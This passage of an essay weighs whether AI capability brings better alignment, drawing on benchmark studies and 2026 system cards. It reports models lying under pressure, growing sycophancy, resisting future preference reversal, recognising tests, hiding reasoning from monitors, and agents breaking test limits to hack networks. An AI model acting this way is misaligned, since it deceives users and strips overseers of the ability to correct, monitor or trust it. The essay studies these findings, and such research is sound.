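| Natural selection | Nobody | Slowly, through genes | Only humans, and only recently |
| Dog breeding | The breeder | Slowly, through genes | No |
| Bringing up a child | Partly the parents, partly the child's own brain | Quickly, through learning | More and more with age |
| Training a language model | The developer | Quickly, through changes to its internal settings | Largely, from human text |

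The results with dogs are fairly encouraging. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong oxytocin response to human faces (oxytocin is a hormone involved in bonding). Dogs of many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression. Breeders mostly got what they selected for, even though they couldn't explain to a dog what they wanted.

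But no breeder has had to control a dog more intelligent than herself. She can fence in a dangerous dog or have it put down, and try again with the next litter. We also don't know what dogs would do with more power. A superintelligent dog might love its owners and still replace them with people it liked better, who stayed home and threw the ball all day.

It also matters whose interests the breeder has in mind. A good guard dog is well aligned with its owner but not with the postman. Breeders have produced flat-faced dogs that people find adorable but that struggle to breathe.

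Even if dogs are the right comparison, they don't support the third premise. Breeders produced gentle dogs by choosing gentle parents. A breeder who selected only for cleverness would have no particular reason to expect gentle puppies.

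## Capability and alignment measured in AI systems

Researchers can test AI systems directly, so we don't have to infer what they are like from people, apes or dogs. If more capable systems turn out to be better aligned, optimists no longer need the human analogy, and if they turn out to be worse aligned, even a strong link between capability and good values in people would be little comfort.

### Models in place of people

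In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put all the tests on the same scale. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across the models. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so it summarizes a model's performance across the tests roughly as general mental ability summarizes a person's.

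They then correlated this capability score with the models' scores on a range of safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They reversed some of the safety scores so that a higher number always meant safer. They used Spearman's version of the correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw scores:

ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on alignment. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8.

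A sample of 26 models is tiny by the standards of psychology. A correlation has to be above about 0.39 or below about -0.39 for us to distinguish it from zero. The real threshold is even higher, because this figure assumes the models are unrelated, while several versions from one developer share much of their training, somewhat as if a study of 26 people included sets of twins.

### Which scores rose with capability in 2024

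Ren and colleagues list "Smarter AIs will be more moral" among the "dubious" arguments against working on machine ethics. The argument draws an analogy with people, in whom intelligence and cooperation go together. They respond to it with measurements. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the bet used earlier for people, assuming the normal pattern.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | ρ with capability | The more capable of a random pair scores better |
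|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 | 81% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 81% |
| Gives answers that an AI judge prefers | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 80% |
| Gives answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 72% |
| Avoids prejudiced answers to ambiguous questions | BBQ | -0.37 | 37% |
| Resists a rival model's attempts to trick it into helping with harm | TAP | -0.43 | 35% |
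| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | -0.50 | 33% |
| Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | Sycophancy | -0.67 | 26% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | -0.88 | 15% |

ETHICS behaves like another capability test. Its scores correlate at 0.82 with the single number that captures 71% of the variation in 12 capability tests, and a typical one of those tests must correlate with that number at about 0.84. ETHICS measures whether a model can tell right from wrong, which Myers and Everett call moral competence, so this correlation does not by itself show that more capable models act more morally. On the tests of how models act, MACHIAVELLI and the one for sycophancy, more capable models tend to do worse.

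Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in capability as progress on safety. They think this is possible with about half of the safety benchmarks they studied.

The sycophancy result is the most worrying one about conduct. It also held among base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to be assistants, with a correlation of -0.66. Ratings from people who like flattery therefore can't be the whole explanation. A model that predicts text well may be better at working out what the user believes and agreeing with it. A weak model might disagree more often only because it hasn't worked out what the user wants to hear.

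The WMDP result shows that harmful knowledge grows along with useful knowledge, and Ren and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable. The result isn't about alignment, though, since an AI can have harmful knowledge without bad values, as a chemist can know how to make nerve gas without being a bad person.

### Lying under pressure

TruthfulQA is a poor test of honesty, because a model that repeats a popular myth it has absorbed is mistaken rather than lying. Early models did worse on it as they grew, since they repeated more misconceptions, but even larger models did better. Extrapolating from the early trend would have wrongly predicted a continued decline.

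Several of the same researchers built a better test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), with 1,500 examples about checkable facts. For each example, they ask the model about the fact several times in a neutral way and treat its answers as its belief if they agree. Separately, they put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. They count it as a lie if the model then contradicts its belief, but not if it evades or refuses.

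Among ten well-known models, the share of examples that produced a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model, and a rough stand-in for capability) had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and -0.60 with honesty. The honesty correlation implies that in a random pair of models, the one with more compute is more honest only about 29% of the time.

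The real decline in honesty is probably smaller than that. A weak model often contradicts itself even when nobody is pressing it, and in those cases it has no belief to lie about. Suppose two models both lie half the time when they have a belief, but the weak one has a belief in 40% of the examples and the strong one in 80%. The weak model will lie in 20% of all examples and the strong one in 40%, though they are equally dishonest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models did pass the consistency checks more often, so this effect must explain some of the measured decline.

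The model's operator may also want a false press statement, so larger models could score worse partly because they are more obedient, like the carmaker's engineer.

Even so, a correlation of -0.60 is far from the strong positive one an optimist would hope for. Ren and colleagues infer that high honesty scores probably come from design decisions and later training, and two small experiments support this. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by about 12 and 9 points. Adjusting the models' internal representations instead raised them by about 7 and 13 points.

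### Whether preferences become more coherent and more alike

A model's good conduct on a test might be a collection of unrelated habits. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have something more like a system of values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these states, presenting each pair in both orders.

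They fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ²:

chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μx - μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

As before, Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the AI system will choose x about 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts the system's choices, the more they seem to come from one consistent ranking.

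More capable models fitted the formula better. They also had fewer cycles, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, while the largest models had them in less than 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

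The models' preferences also grew more alike as capability rose. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models are trained on much the same text. This convergence would link capability to good values only if the preferences the models converge on are good.

The evidence is mixed. More capable models placed less value on outcomes that would give them coercive power, as we would hope. Models valued non-coercive power moderately, regardless of capability. But, like Häggström's Go-playing AI, more capable models were more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and the more drastic the reversal, the less they liked it. This is a change for the worse for developers who need to correct a model's mistakes, though Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist retraining.

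Some of the values are plainly bad. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It may deny holding such views if asked. It's hard to know how seriously to take these results, because a forced choice between A and B may not predict what a system does with real power. But the answers become more consistent with scale, which random noise would not do, so their consistency is harder to dismiss than any particular exchange rate.

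### Whether errors become more systematic

A capable system with bad goals is most dangerous if it pursues them steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail like that or just make a mess. They split errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model gives 14 four times in a row. Its average is off by 4, so its squared bias is 16 and its variance is zero. Another model answers 6, 14, 6 and 14. Its average is right, but its variance is 16. Both have the same total error, but only the first makes the same error each time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

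The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. A larger share of the models' error was random when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was also true when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the pattern isn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

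The effect of size depended on difficulty. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as random or became more so, though the trend towards more randomness was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models learned which point to aim for more quickly than they learned to reach it reliably.

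Rising incoherence is good news if you mainly fear a machine that consistently pursues the wrong goal. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, a small model with a bias² of 8 and a variance of 8 has an incoherence of 50%, while a larger model with a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3 has an incoherence of 75%.

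More importantly, nearly all these tasks had a right answer. Hägele and colleagues think the training objective matched what the designers wanted, but they worry about cases where it doesn't. As models improve, random error and failure to learn the objective should both shrink, leaving the gap between the objective and what people wanted. For example, if developers accidentally reward flattery, more capable models may flatter users more reliably.

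### Reports on the 2026 models

All of these studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. The main evidence about the newest models comes from government testers and from the developers, who publish a report called a system card with each release.

In its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card*, Anthropic already considered that model broadly well-aligned. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, Opus 5 scored better than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 on the company's automated audit of behavior. It also cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. Opus 5 is substantially more capable than Opus 4.8, so capability and measured alignment rose together.

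Capability and alignment don't always rise together, even within one company. Anthropic doesn't rate Opus 5 as more capable overall than its strongest models, yet Opus 5 got better alignment scores. The results are even more uneven for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. In Anthropic's browser tests without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time against Mythos 5 and under 1% of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model released at about the same time. Differences in training seem a likelier cause of such a large gap than differences in general capability.

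Opus 5 is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but makes up slightly more factual claims. Anthropic also reviewed more than a million of Opus 5's training transcripts and found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Better alignment scores haven't brought Anthropic's risk ratings down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 calls the alignment risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic also rates the risk for Opus 5 as very low but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. Alignment scores and risk ratings can rise together because the ratings also take into account how much people rely on a model, what it has access to and how well it could hide its actions.

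Outside critics think even "very low" is too confident. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the thoroughness of the report on that earlier model but argues that some of the report's reassuring conclusions rest on tests that Anthropic's own findings put in doubt.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, are similar in some ways. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and much harder to trick into breaking its rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

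But on September 28, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models do. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target will later install.

OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because OpenAI's claim is about violations overall and AISI's is about one kind of attack in one kind of test. A model could break fewer rules in general but still break more when hacking is the quickest way to finish a job. Astra may also attempt attacks that Sol wouldn't have been able to begin. We can't tell from this evidence how much of the increase comes from weaker restraint and how much from greater skill.

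AISI had already seen something similar outside a simulation. During a routine cyber evaluation, it found 19 cases in which AI agents acted outside the limits of the test, and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three simulated networks and retrieve a "flag". The prompt listed several systems as off limits, but the agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

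UK AISI traced 17 of the cases to 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, and two to one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The other 44 runs had no cases. AISI wasn't trying to compare the models, and it says the 19 cases weren't separate incidents, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

Anthropic's own monitoring found a much lower rate than 9 in 43. Within the company, Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the rate for Mythos 5 was similar. The per-run and per-response rates aren't directly comparable because a run contains many responses. Most everyday requests also give a model no reason to bypass restrictions.

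### Safety training, incapacity and test recognition

A clear trend across models would not show that capability causes alignment, because newer models usually get more safety training as well as more compute. Suppose the amount of safety training correlates at 0.8 with capability and 0.6 with alignment, and capability has no effect on alignment. Capability and alignment will still correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but the correlation will disappear among models with the same amount of safety training. Companies can also hold back models that misbehave in tests, so the data may leave out the worst-behaved ones.

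Weak models can look good because they lack the skill to misbehave. For example, a model that can't find a hole in a network can't escape through one. This makes capable models look worse by comparison, as it probably does on MASK, and so lowers the correlation, while safety training raises it.

Recognizing tests has the opposite effect, because it makes the most capable models look better behaved than they are. For example, a weak model might misbehave 10% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time, but neither does so when it recognizes a test. If the weak model recognizes one test in ten and the strong model nine in ten, testers will record misbehavior rates of 9% for the weak model and 2% for the strong one, so the worse model will look better.

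Testers can look for signs that a model is aware of being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Anthropic's other recent models, but when Anthropic examined its internal activity, it found cases where Opus 5 had represented the presence of a grader without mentioning it. So a model that writes less about tests isn't necessarily less aware of them.

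OpenAI has a related problem with Astra, which has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. The company found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring, and it has seen no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. But it warns that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that not having observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

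### An experiment that would isolate capability

To find out how capability alone affects alignment, researchers would have to train models of, say, eight sizes on the same text and give them identical safety training. They would need several separately trained copies of each size, because a difference between single models could be due to chance. They would also have to test the models in situations that the smallest could understand and exploit, and that the largest couldn't distinguish from real use.

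It would be better still to repeat the experiment with different amounts of safety training, which would let researchers estimate

alignment = a + b × capability + c × safety training + d × (capability × safety training)

If the human analogy holds, b should be positive, meaning that capability improves alignment even without effort from developers. The effect of that effort is captured by c. If d is positive, more capable models gain more from the same alignment training, but only if developers provide it.

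None of the studies above ran quite this experiment, but some did parts of it. The base models in *Safetywashing* had no assistant training, yet their sycophancy still rose with capability. The Qwen3 models share a design, but Hägele and colleagues used them to study errors rather than motives. The experiments on MASK and on emergent misalignment instead changed conduct while leaving capability about the same. Together, these studies suggest that c is large but give no sign that b is.

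One obstacle is that a company can't afford to train its largest model 20 times. Another is that a trend across the eight sizes might not continue to a ninth, as with TruthfulQA.

### A hopeful and a worried reading

An optimist can argue that developers are succeeding at alignment. Their newest models are more capable than those of two years ago and do better on most of the alignment tests the developers report. Models learn what people consider right as a by-product of becoming more capable, and safety training can build on that knowledge. When Opus 5 broke restrictions, Anthropic found that it was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

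For everyday use, I think this reading fits the evidence better than the gloomy one.

This does little to support the analogy with people, though, because the result comes from training. A company that stopped that training could not count on capability to produce the same result.

A pessimist can answer that the good scores come from the situations that matter least. In ordinary use, models seldom have much to gain from breaking the rules. In AISI's hacking tests, where they did have something to gain, some of the most capable models broke the rules more often. Hacking a server also harms its owner even if the model was only trying to finish its task. And models are getting better at the skills that would let them hide misconduct, which makes good results increasingly hard to interpret.

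When Anthropic's filters flag certain requests to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this makes the combined system slightly less aligned on some measures, but still considers the arrangement safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.
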